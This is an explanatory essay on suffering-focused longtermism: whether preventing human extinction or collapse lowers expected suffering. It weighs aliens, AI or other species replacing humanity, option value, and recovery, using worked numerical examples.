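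Buhler is very uncertain about the size of the effect and discusses a serious objection to it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so compassionate agents could expand as fast as possible and act on their values afterwards. Carl Shulman, whose work both sides draw on, argues that agents who want to create rich, happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand. This is reassuring for people with low exchange rates but less so for people with high ones, because agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives have a reason to race for territory, while those who fear astronomical suffering may have a reason to hold back.

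A world government or a single dominant AI could stop the competition that selects against concern for others, but the outcome would then depend on the values that authority already had.

### Complex value and simple suffering

Many longtermists believe that value is complex. On this view, a very good world needs many things together, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom and variety, and a world that lacks any of them may lose most of its value. DiGiovanni points out that this belief weakens the argument that the future will be good because powerful agents will aim at good things. A complex goal is harder to achieve than a simple one and may take far more resources.

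Suffering does not seem complex in the same way. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world that contains only intense, mindless pleasure with a world that contains only intense pain. Hurka thinks the first may be good but surely not very good, while the second is very bad. Someone who agrees should expect many futures to contain much that she thinks is bad and little that she thinks is good. The argument has less force for hedonists, who hold that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter, because the intense, mindless pleasure they value is as simple as pain and may be just as easy to produce.

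In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) develop the idea that value is fragile without assuming that suffering takes priority. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. A future could easily fall short of this. For example, if its value is the product of five factors and it scores 80% on each, it achieves only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the possible value.

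Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future that most people today would welcome, in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, nature flourishes, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. They describe many ways such a world could still lose most of its potential value. It might be tiny compared with what was possible. It might treat digital minds as property although they deserve rights, or give them votes and let them displace human values that mattered. It might also permit some suffering out of respect for people's autonomy, which would be a grave mistake if suffering matters much more than its leaders believe.

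At a low exchange rate, most of these worlds would still be better than extinction. For people with low rates, the argument therefore makes survival less valuable but not negative, and gives them more reason to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that many other projects rival avoiding existential catastrophe in expected value, so altruists should not simply maximise the chance of avoiding it. At high exchange rates, fragility can make survival bad in expectation, because the suffering in imperfect worlds counts in full while much of their happiness may count for little.

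### How likely the best and worst futures are

Gloor estimates that a near-ideal settled future, with close to the greatest possible happiness and only some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than a settled future with far less happiness. His first guess was nearer 100 times, but he lowered it because other people are more optimistic. He thinks there are many more ways for settlement to turn out badly or indifferently than extremely well, and that competition and coordination failures are hard to overcome. He would raise his estimate of the chance of a near-ideal outcome, perhaps to 10%, if, for example, many countries banned factory farming or leading countries reached a major agreement on AI.

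He also considers the very worst outcomes rare. Most futures with great suffering would also contain some happiness, possibly much more happiness than suffering. His odds are a personal judgement. The closest published comparison, *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, reviews quantitative predictions and finds that futures in which humanity never comes close to its potential are roughly as likely as existential catastrophes, but this is little help in estimating how often humanity would do extremely well.

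Even if Gloor's odds are right, survival could be good or bad in expectation. Suppose there are 41 equally likely settled futures. One is near-ideal, with 1,000 units of happiness in rich, varied lives and negligible suffering. Each of the other 40 contains 20 units of simple pleasure and 10 units of suffering. All 41 together contain 1,800 units of happiness and 400 of suffering, so survival is good in expectation if it takes less than 4.5 units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering. For someone who thinks simple pleasure has no value, that limit falls to 2.5. If the near-ideal future also contains only 100 units of happiness, that person should consider survival bad even if one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering.

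The size of the best outcome therefore matters as much as its probability. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that their optimism requires the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, even if most futures are not good. They expect this to be true because agents in the good futures would deliberately use their resources to create value.

### What else the value of survival depends on

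Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines how different theories of value compare a world in which humanity survives past some date with one in which it dies out by then. The comparison covers every being that matters morally, including animals and digital minds. In the surviving world, the cause of extinction is absent as far as possible. For example, if a nuclear war would kill everyone, the comparison is with a world without the war, rather than one in which a few people survive it.

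Counting animals' suffering weakens a famous objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart objected that this view would favour using a weapon that killed all human beings painlessly. Mogensen points out that this doesn't follow unless the weapon also kills every other being capable of suffering, because animals would otherwise go on suffering after the last human died.

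Mogensen also challenges the claim that survival must be bad if adding happy people is neutral and adding miserable people is bad. He compares worlds like these, where each number is a person's lifetime welfare:

| World | Existing person | First new person | Second new person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds two people with lives worth living. C is plausibly better than B, because the second new person gains 4 units and the first loses only 2. C therefore cannot be worse than A, even though it adds a miserable person as well as a happy one. On this reasoning, happy lives can offset the badness of miserable lives without being good in themselves.

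If adding happy people is neutral, it can also cancel out good things. Suppose extinction would leave the one existing person with a welfare of 5, while survival would raise it to 6 and add a new person at 1. An outcome with both people at 5 would be better than survival, since total welfare would be higher and equally shared. But it would not be better than extinction, because the only difference is an additional happy person. The survival outcome therefore cannot be better than extinction either. Someone who regards new happy lives as neutral may have trouble showing that human survival is good, even if she expects everyone to live well and values other things that survival would preserve.

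The total view raises a different difficulty if wild animals have lives slightly worth living. Land vertebrates have declined by about 28% in forty years, so a flourishing human civilisation may displace a much larger number of modestly happy animals. One could favour the humans by holding that some goods, such as scientific understanding or artistic creativity, outrank any amount of simple pleasure. On such a view, the best human lives might also outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad. Mogensen suggests this could apply to chickens raised for meat if their lives are only slightly bad, though many people would dispute that premise.

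Critical-level theories add up how far each person's welfare lies above or below a fixed positive level. If the level is 5, a mildly happy life at 3 subtracts 2 from the total. Most wild animals would probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, in which case humanity's destruction of wildlife would count in favour of human survival. Digital minds could reverse that judgement. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that an economy of copied human minds would make heavy use of copies that exist for only minutes or hours. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of such brief lives could be bad on a critical-level view even if they were all happy.

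## What would follow human extinction

If humanity died out, the amount of suffering that followed would depend on who or what was left. Wild animals could live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and another species might evolve and build a civilisation. Aliens, or an AI that had killed humanity, might settle the planets that humans would have reached. All these possibilities contribute to *S*₂, the suffering expected after extinction. Preventing extinction reduces expected suffering only if *S*₂ is greater than *S*₁, the suffering expected if humanity survives.

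### How the cause of extinction matters

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some life on Earth to outlast humanity unless the cause of extinction is a misaligned AI, certain kinds of nanotechnology or a cosmic catastrophe. A virus adapted to humans would leave nearly all other animals unharmed. A nuclear winter or asteroid impact that killed all humans would probably kill most large animals too, but fish, insects and small crustaceans might survive.

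| Cause of extinction | Wild animals | New intelligent species | Aliens settle the region | AI settles the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | Nearly all survive | Possible | Possible | No |
| Nuclear winter or asteroid | Some survive | Possible, but slower | Possible | No |
| Catastrophe that sterilises Earth | None survive | No | Possible | No |
| Misaligned AI | May all die | Unlikely | Only where the AI has not expanded | Likely |

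An expanding AI might use so much of the Sun's energy that animals on Earth died. Extinction by AI would then end wild animal suffering, but the AI would still occupy the region. This difference affects what suffering-focused people recommend. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Gloor, who considers most work against extinction unpromising for downside-focused people but makes an exception for AI alignment. They also quote Tomasik, who stopped supporting work on the other extinction risks, partly because he thought malicious biotechnology was fairly likely to kill everyone if it caused a catastrophe at all.

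### Wild animals without people

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years. If most wild animals have bad lives, their suffering could continue for all that time. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to keep reducing wild animal populations by destroying habitat if humanity stays on Earth, but these populations could recover after human extinction. The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could develop the technology to end suffering in nature, so even a negative utilitarian should not assume that human extinction would be good.

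DiGiovanni considers wild animal suffering one of the strongest suffering-focused reasons to prevent extinction, but he doubts people would help wild animals by default. Factory farming might end because meat substitutes become cheaper, but reducing suffering in the wild would take a large, deliberate project. Conservationists and even many ethical vegans would oppose it, and governments may want more wild habitat to store carbon. He also suggests that AI systems that feel nothing might be able to do the work without people.

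The possible benefit of human survival for wild animals is limited to Earth, while surviving humans might spread wildlife to many planets. DiGiovanni's earlier calculation assumed that people would end all wild animal suffering on Earth. If they prevented only a third of it, even a one-in-three-million chance that they would spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth would cancel the benefit.

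### Another intelligent species

Whether a new technological species would evolve after human extinction depends partly on how improbable our own evolution was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the evolution of a species like ours required several "hard steps", developments so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Evolution would have to repeat only the steps that the surviving animals' ancestors had not completed, which would be more steps if only simple animals survived.

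Suppose one step remains, with a constant chance of happening each year. If the step takes 10 billion years on average, the chance that it happens in the 1.1 billion years left is about 10%. If it takes 100 million years on average, it is almost certain to happen. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the evolution of human-like beings was more predictable than Carter's model implies. The paper offers a testable alternative but does not claim to disprove the model.

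Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect another civilisation to be worse than a human one by human standards, because people's considered values probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure. Several readers of their draft disagreed because they expected their own considered values not to depend on being human. A different species could be better than humans in some respects. Intelligent ants, for instance, might coordinate well enough to avoid building an AI they could not control.

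DiGiovanni finds evidence both for and against the view that humans are kinder than the average species that might settle space. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they plan attacks on one another to a degree unique among primates. Nobody can say whether humanity is kinder than average, because it is the only known example of such a species.

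### How much worse the replacement would have to be

DiGiovanni states a condition that must hold if human settlement would cause suffering but preventing extinction would still reduce the total. Let *p* be the chance that others settle space after human extinction, and let *x* be the number of times worse their settlement would be. Suppose that surviving humans are certain to settle space and cause *D* units of suffering there, and ignore the comparatively small amount on Earth. Then

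suffering if humanity survives = *D*

expected suffering after extinction = *p* × *x* × *D*

Extinction leads to more expected suffering than human settlement only if *p* × *x* exceeds 1, so *x* must exceed 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.25, others must be more than four times as bad as humans. For example, if human settlement would cause 100 units of suffering, extinction leads to 75 expected units when *x* is 3 and 125 when *x* is 5. DiGiovanni reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the probability at 30%, which lowers the threshold to about 3.3.

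This version assumes that others would settle as large a region as humans. They would probably start later, because another species on Earth might need millions of years to develop the technology and aliens billions. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so a later start means a smaller region. If *x* measures how much worse others are per unit of territory, and they reach only a fraction *f* of the territory humans would have reached, *x* must exceed 1/(*p* × *f*). With *p* at 0.25 and *f* at one half, the threshold doubles from 4 to 8.

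The expansion of the universe alone raises the threshold only slightly. The farthest point reachable from Earth is now about 17 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by roughly a billion light years for each billion years of delay. A species that left 100 million years later than humans would lose about 2% of the reachable volume. One that left a billion years later would lose about a sixth, which would raise the threshold from 4 to 4.8. Late settlers could lose much more if other civilisations had already taken the nearby galaxies.

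Surviving humans might also never leave Earth. If they have a one-half chance of settling space, and their presence on Earth prevents another intelligent species from evolving there, survival leads to only 0.5 × *D*. A replacement species with *p* at 0.25 then needs to be only twice as bad as humans. The threshold for aliens stays at 4, because they would arrive whether humans stayed on Earth or died out, so human survival changes the outcome only if humans would settle the region.

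A derivation by Brauner and Grosse-Holz helps show whether *x* could be as high as 4. They assume that a non-human civilisation would have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one, and no larger a total of the two. Suppose human settlement would produce 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. A civilisation with the same total of 60 but half the ratio would produce about 43 units of happiness and 17 of suffering, so *x* would be only 1.7. If it produced no happiness at all, it would produce 60 units of suffering and *x* would be 6. But if its total were also half as large, *x* would be 3.

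In this example, *x* exceeds 4 only if the others produce very little happiness but still affect nearly as much welfare as humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think many aliens would have goals unrelated to human values, which suggests that they would create less happiness and less suffering. *x* could be higher if human settlement would be much happier than in the example, because a replacement of the same size could then contain far more suffering than the human settlement.

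Replacement also matters to people who think human settlement would be good. At an exchange rate of 1, the human future in the example is worth 40 units. If extinction brings a 25% chance of the civilisation with half the ratio, extinction has an expected value of about 6, so survival adds 34 units instead of 40. If the replacement would contain only suffering, extinction is worth −15 and survival adds 55. Considering replacement always gives pessimists about human settlement a reason to value survival more if they expect the replacement to be bad too, while it can raise or lower an optimist's estimate.

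If an AI causes human extinction and then settles space, *p* is close to 1, and the AI needs to be only slightly worse than humans for human survival to reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human settlement would be better on nearly all moral views, but DiGiovanni tentatively expects such an AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

### How common expanding civilisations are

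For the other causes of extinction, *p* depends heavily on aliens. Hanson and colleagues use a model of "grabby" civilisations to estimate how common aliens are. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent civilisations like ours from appearing there. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply their chance of arising increases over time.

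The argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. If advanced life requires *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all in the time available rises with the *n*th power of that time. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some of them by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear much later than humanity did. To explain why humans appeared so early, Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before then.

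"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding "grabby" civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expanded too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Astronomers might not see it coming, because a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does and already controls most of the places from which it would be visible.

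If this model is right, *p* is close to 1 and human extinction mainly changes who settles the region. Aliens would take longer to reach Earth than to meet human settlers halfway, but a delay of about a billion years would matter little if they then used stars that burn for trillions of years. At a *p* of 0.9, aliens would need to be only about 1.1 times as bad as humans for human survival to reduce suffering.

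The estimate depends on the disputed hard-steps model. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, instead uses a simpler model of anything, such as self-copying probes, that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us. In this model, if the spread began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, launches from one galaxy in a million would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would have been enough.

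In Kipping's model, the share of the universe that is still empty falls exponentially as launches become more common. If a given launch rate fills half the universe, a rate ten times higher would fill 99.9% of it, and a rate ten times lower about 7%. These shares describe the universe today, and the chance that somebody eventually settles the region around Earth would be higher. But nobody knows the launch rate even to within a factor of a thousand, so the model is compatible with a *p* near 0 or near 1.

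Human existence provides only ambiguous evidence about the rate, because people could not have evolved in a region that was already full. Kipping explains that under the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, finding ourselves in an empty region gives little information about how much of the universe is full. The self-indication assumption instead gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If conditions that produce more observers also produce more launches, the number of observers is greatest when about 63% of the universe is full. Kipping describes this weighting as heuristic and notes that no theory of anthropic reasoning is settled.

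The lack of visible alien empires is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing the obvious signs astronomers usually look for. Hanson and colleagues also allow that settled regions might look only subtly different, in which case they could no longer infer a high expansion speed from the empty sky.

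### Whether humans would relieve suffering elsewhere

If the universe already contains suffering, surviving humans might be able to reduce it, which DiGiovanni calls a "cosmic rescue". The victims might be animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider whether future people might conclude that basic physical processes have morally relevant experiences or, if we live in a simulation, find a way to help beings outside it.

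For someone who cares only about preventing bad things, they compare the suffering that humanity's descendants would relieve with the suffering they would create on purpose. Their estimate, which they describe as "wild guesses", has four main factors:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that people would care about after reflection.
- If it is, future agents spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad there and the rest on creating new good things.
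- They spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on goals that are the opposite of altruistic.
- A unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create.

Altruistic spending therefore relieves 5% (0.20 × 0.25) of the suffering it would relieve if all of it went to rescues. Anti-altruistic spending creates suffering at the full rate, but is only a fortieth (2.5%) of altruistic spending. The relief is twice the harm, so survival reduces suffering in expectation.

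DiGiovanni accepts the other factors but claims that his lower ratio of 10 to 1 reverses the conclusion. He chose this ratio partly because agents who mean to help may spread life and so increase suffering. The table gives each amount as a percentage of the suffering that altruistic and anti-altruistic resources together could create or relieve.

| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Suffering relieved | Suffering created | Relief divided by harm |
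|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.5 |

His claim holds, because the break-even ratio is 20 to 1, and at 10 to 1 future agents create twice as much suffering as they relieve. But the result is just as sensitive to the other guesses. At 10 to 1, relief and harm would be equal if the chance that the universe is already full of such beings were 40% instead of 20%, or if altruists spent half their resources on rescues.

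Even 40 to 1 may be too optimistic for this purpose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound, because the universe might not contain enough suffering for a quarter of all altruistic spending to be used on reducing it. Future altruists might also disagree with a suffering-focused person about what counts as help. Tomasik, for example, expects that people who came to care about experiences in basic physics would probably try to make them more vivid, which he would oppose.

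The estimate also leaves out the suffering that other projects would cause new beings as a side effect. Suppose the civilisation described earlier, with 1,000 units of resources, put an expected 5% of its 40 altruistic units into rescues, and each unit spent on rescues relieved 100 units of suffering. The rescues would relieve 200 units of suffering and the minds created to be miserable would experience 100, leaving a net benefit of 100. The civilisation's other projects would cause 959 units of suffering as a side effect, more than nine times that benefit.

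## Whether survival lets later generations decide

Any forecast of whether the future will be good depends on guesses about aliens, digital minds and the values of distant descendants, so some longtermists think people today shouldn't try to settle the question. Extinction is permanent, but a surviving humanity can keep studying the question and act on the answer. If its descendants found that colonizing space would cause terrible suffering, they could stay on Earth. On this argument, even someone who suspects the future will be bad should want to prevent extinction, because survival has option value, meaning that it keeps the choice open for people who may know more.

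Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes two versions of the argument that survival lets later generations decide. In 2014 William MacAskill wrote that if humanity survives, it can always choose later to let itself go extinct or, more realistically, to shrink its population considerably. Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. In a footnote, he adds that humanity would ideally also gain the means to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely case that it chose to after long deliberation. He warns that this power might be beneficial only if people were already wise enough not to use it by mistake.

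The idea of option value comes from the economics of investment. Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, explains it with a student considering a £1,000 laptop that she will not need if she gets a job that provides one. Buying it today has an expected net value of £2,285. Waiting four days for the employer's answer is worth about £2,587, because she can skip the purchase if she gets the job. Waiting helps only if she can postpone the decision, cannot fully reverse the purchase, and will learn something relevant while she can still act on it.

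Human survival seems to meet these conditions. Later people will probably know far more than we do, which could make them better judges even if their values differ somewhat from ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone who cares about only one thing, and whose descendants care equally about that thing and two others. The descendants might still achieve more of what she wants than she could, because they understand the universe better and reason more clearly.

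But settling space is also hard to reverse. DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, warns that if settlement begins before people have reflected together for long enough, the distances between civilisations could severely limit their ability to coordinate on any moral priority. So the reasoning that supports avoiding extinction also supports delaying settlement.

### Who would get to decide

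Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that survival has option value but think it is fairly small. Later people would decide better than we can if they had better values, understood more clearly what settlement would be like, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. But to refrain from settling space, they would have to do well enough in all three respects. They might have to give up large economic gains, and they would have to be able to stop every group that wanted to leave, which even excellent values would not guarantee.

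People who met all these conditions would be unlikely to cause a disaster, and if they settled space, they would probably do it carefully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people today.

Gloor makes the same objection in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. If people work only on extinction now and leave moral philosophy and s-risks to their descendants, he argues, suffering-focused conclusions will be acted on only in the futures that least need it. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, such as lock-in by a cruel regime, rather than from plans people adopt after years of careful thought. Waiting could therefore let some of these disasters happen, because people today may be better placed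 to prevent them than anyone later.

Rozendal thinks the argument's weakest assumption is that later people could act on what they learn. They would need both the ability and the motivation to change humanity's course, and a humanity with both would probably have a good future anyway. He allows for rare exceptions. A wise and powerful humanity might find good reason to think the future would be better without it, but extinction would be its highest priority only if it had no other way to improve the future much. The same power could also let a few people end a civilisation that was going extremely well.

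Rozendal says in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from his thesis, that he learned the arguments for this objection from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation, and he cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Agreement among these authors is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than if each had thought of it independently.

### How much suffering the option removes

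Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful rulers control 40% of surviving futures and would stop a disaster once they understood it, while careless rulers control the other 60% and would not. If nobody intervened, each future under careful rulers would contain 4 units of suffering and each future under careless rulers 14, for an average of 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 14 = 10 units. Even if careful rulers prevented all the suffering in their futures, the average would fall only to 0.60 × 14 = 8.4 units. Later generations would stop the disaster in 40% of futures but remove only 16% of the expected suffering.

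| Futures under careful rulers | Suffering without intervention: careful rulers | Suffering without intervention: careless rulers | Average without the option | Average with the option | Share removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 4 | 14 | 10 | 8.4 | 16% |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 40% | 1 | 16 | 10 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 90% | 4 | 14 | 5 | 1.4 | 72% |

The option removes 40% of the suffering only if careful rulers would otherwise cause as much of it as careless ones. The more suffering their care would prevent anyway, the less the option removes.

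If a future without people contains 2 units of suffering, survival still raises expected suffering in every case with 40% careful rulers. With 4 and 14 units, survival lowers expected suffering only if careful rulers control more than about 86% of futures. Someone confident that wise people will end up in charge can therefore defend the option value argument even on suffering-focused grounds. Gloor is not confident of this and doubts that a long period of careful reflection is even the most likely outcome.

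Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option. When the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, an option that always replaced a bad future with an empty one would be worth about 0.22, or about three times as much.

They add that option value is not a separate kind of value. A complete forecast of the future would already include the chance that later people turn back, so adding option value would count that chance twice.

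### Uncertainty about moral views

The argument appeals most to people who don't know which moral view they would accept after ideal reflection. To illustrate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a person who gives equal credence (subjective probability) to a suffering-focused view and to a balanced view that also values creating good things. She also thinks it equally likely that the future's rulers will be indifferent to her values or that they will hold exactly the values she would reach after reflection. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

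| Moral view | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If reflection supports the suffering-focused view, good rulers will stay on Earth, so the −10 becomes 0. Indifferent rulers will settle space whatever reflection supports. The expected value rises from −3.75 to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5 units, but settlement still looks bad overall. An option that prevented every bad outcome in the table would be worth 28.75 units.

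With the same numbers, a person needs about 54% credence in the balanced view before settlement looks good without the option, and about 51% with it. If the option also worked under indifferent rulers, any credence above zero would be enough. These thresholds assume that both moral views measure value on a common scale, which Rozendal discusses as an unsolved problem for this kind of calculation.

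Some defenders of option value claim that a credence of 1% to 20% in upside-focused views is enough to make reducing extinction risk a top priority. Gloor thinks this is too low. He considers option value highly relevant once the credence is "reasonably large", but gives no exact figure. Even then, he thinks improving the futures in which humanity survives is probably at least as important for upside-focused views as reducing extinction risk, and easier to justify to people who are unsure about population ethics.

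How much someone gains by leaving the choice to later people also depends on what she is uncertain about. She gains a lot if she trusts them but can't decide between moral views, and nothing if she understands her own values but fears that later rulers won't be altruistic.

### What remains of the argument

Gloor rejects only the naive version of the argument. He thinks some risk would remain even after long reflection, so careful people might still have disasters to prevent. For example, a compassionate society might discover that some of its software can suffer.

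Later people may also find considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Gloor suggests these could come from infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds containing infinite amounts of value, or from progress in anthropic reasoning. Such work might show that humanity's failure to relieve suffering elsewhere is a greater danger than the suffering it would cause by settling space. Suffering-focused people would then have a stronger reason to want humanity to survive.

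Gloor's third consideration is that the moral views people reach after reflection may be correlated with how good the future is. Suppose that, by upside-focused standards, the future is worth 100 units if most people come to hold upside-focused views and 20 if they don't. The difference arises because people with those views try to build a very good world. Someone who thinks both outcomes equally likely values the future at 60. But if reflection leads her and most other people to upside-focused views, the future is worth 100, so her estimate understates the stakes in the case where she endorses those views. The argument only works if her conclusions would tend to match other people's.

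The correlation can help suffering-focused people too. If reflection leads most people to a suffering-focused view, they will try to prevent suffering, and the future will be less bad by that standard than it seems now. But they can prevent suffering only in futures they control.

### Replies and recent exchanges

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, brought these objections together. It suggests that a world is unlikely to be so terrible if its people can reflect and agree to end it. The post recommends spending some effort now on preventing the worst outcomes, but does not recommend raising extinction risk.

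One commenter thought that even careful reflection under human control might lead to horrifying results. People might accept enormous s-risks in return for enormous benefits, insist on retribution, or severely punish outsiders. The commenter trusts option value most when a person keeps her own options open, since humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what she would. An AI devoted to making paperclips could reflect for a long time too, perhaps about what color to make them. For people with unusual values, the commenter's objection is more serious than Gloor's because it applies even to futures with thoughtful rulers.

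Another comment pointed out that survival also has "option disvalue", since it keeps open the possibility of losing control and creating a worst-case future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid this problem by counting only the option of refusing to settle space for altruistic reasons, an option they think is very unlikely to have negative value. But the danger of losing control still has to appear elsewhere in the forecast.

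Another reader objected to the post's title because people can also keep options open in ways unrelated to extinction. Yet another said that preventing undesirable lock-ins seemed good whatever the future's expected value, but the post's author replied that a bad lock-in might prevent something even worse.

In March 2025 the Forum held a debate week on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* listed the post as a reading against prioritising extinction prevention, and also listed an essay in favour of locking in "good reflective governance". This proposal is meant to make careful rulers more likely instead of relying on survival to produce them. In the example with 40% careful rulers and 4 and 14 units of suffering, suppose the chance of survival is 0.80. Raising that chance by one percentage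 point adds 0.064 units of expected suffering, even with the option, while raising the share of careful rulers by one percentage point removes 0.112 units.

In the week's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that reducing the risk from AI is almost entirely about improving the futures in which "we" survive, where "we" could survive even if all humans died. He thought the end of all intelligence from Earth was mostly a risk from future war. If "we" includes machines, they could be the ones who decide, and whether that choice was worth leaving to them would depend on their values.

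The option value argument would be stronger if later people who kept control reliably steered towards the best futures, because almost everything would then depend on whether humanity reached that point. Forethought, which rejects an exclusive focus on existential risk, accepted in January 2026 that such a focus would be justified if likely futures were split this way between extremely good ones and the rest.

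A more recent defence on the Forum is that survival preserves humanity's capacity to solve problems and correct its mistakes. According to its author, this gives people a reason to act even if they cannot estimate the long-term effects, and it requires no prediction about total welfare. A critic replied that anyone who cares about the welfare of all sentient beings must still believe that people will use this capacity to do more good than harm. The critic would rather set the long-term effects aside and help animals that are suffering now. A defender could instead value the survival of Earth's civilisation for its own sake, but would then need to explain why it matters regardless of how its members treat everyone else.

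## Collapse, recovery, refuges and space settlement

Nuclear wars and pandemics are much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone. A 2008 survey asked researchers how likely various disasters were to do each by 2100. Tomasik reproduces the median answers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*

| Disaster | Kills over a billion people | Kills everyone | Second figure as a share of the first |
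|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, most work against these disasters prevents a collapse that some people would survive.

For people who want to reduce suffering, preventing a collapse can be good even if preventing extinction is bad. Preventing extinction adds a future with people where there would otherwise be none, while preventing a collapse mostly replaces one such future with another, because the survivors might have rebuilt civilisation and settled space anyway. If the rebuilt civilisation would cause more suffering than ours, preventing the collapse can lower expected suffering even though it makes survival more likely.

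Some longtermists assume that a collapse would make little difference in the long run. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, described the view that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-term prospects "relatively unchanged". On that view, preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing smaller catastrophes. Suffering-focused people who accept this view have no long-term reason to prevent a collapse, since the second civilisation would be no worse than the first.

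### Gloor's two questions

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor asks how likely a catastrophe is to delay space settlement instead of preventing it, and how a second advanced civilisation would compare with ours as a source of astronomical suffering. He estimates a chance of about 80 to 93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay settlement. Most of his doubt concerns catastrophes that kill everyone directly, and he thinks survivors would quite probably rebuild.

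The delay itself hardly matters on a cosmic scale. Hanson has estimated that survivors who could share innovations would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a delay of that length would reduce the volume humanity could settle by a few millionths.

Let *r* be the chance that civilisation recovers and settles space, let *S* be the suffering our civilisation would cause if the catastrophe never happened, and let *k* be the number of times as much suffering a rebuilt civilisation would cause. If a failure to recover leaves no suffering, then

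suffering if people prevent the catastrophe = *S*

expected suffering after the catastrophe = *r* × *k* × *S*

Preventing the catastrophe lowers expected suffering only if *k* exceeds 1/*r*, which is about 1.08 when *r* is 0.93 and 1.25 when *r* is 0.80. Both values of *r* are within Gloor's range. Suppose our civilisation would cause 10 units of suffering and a rebuilt one 12, so *k* is 1.2. If *r* is 0.93, the catastrophe leads to 11.2 expected units, so preventing it reduces expected suffering. If *r* is 0.80, the catastrophe leads to 9.6, so preventing it increases expected suffering.

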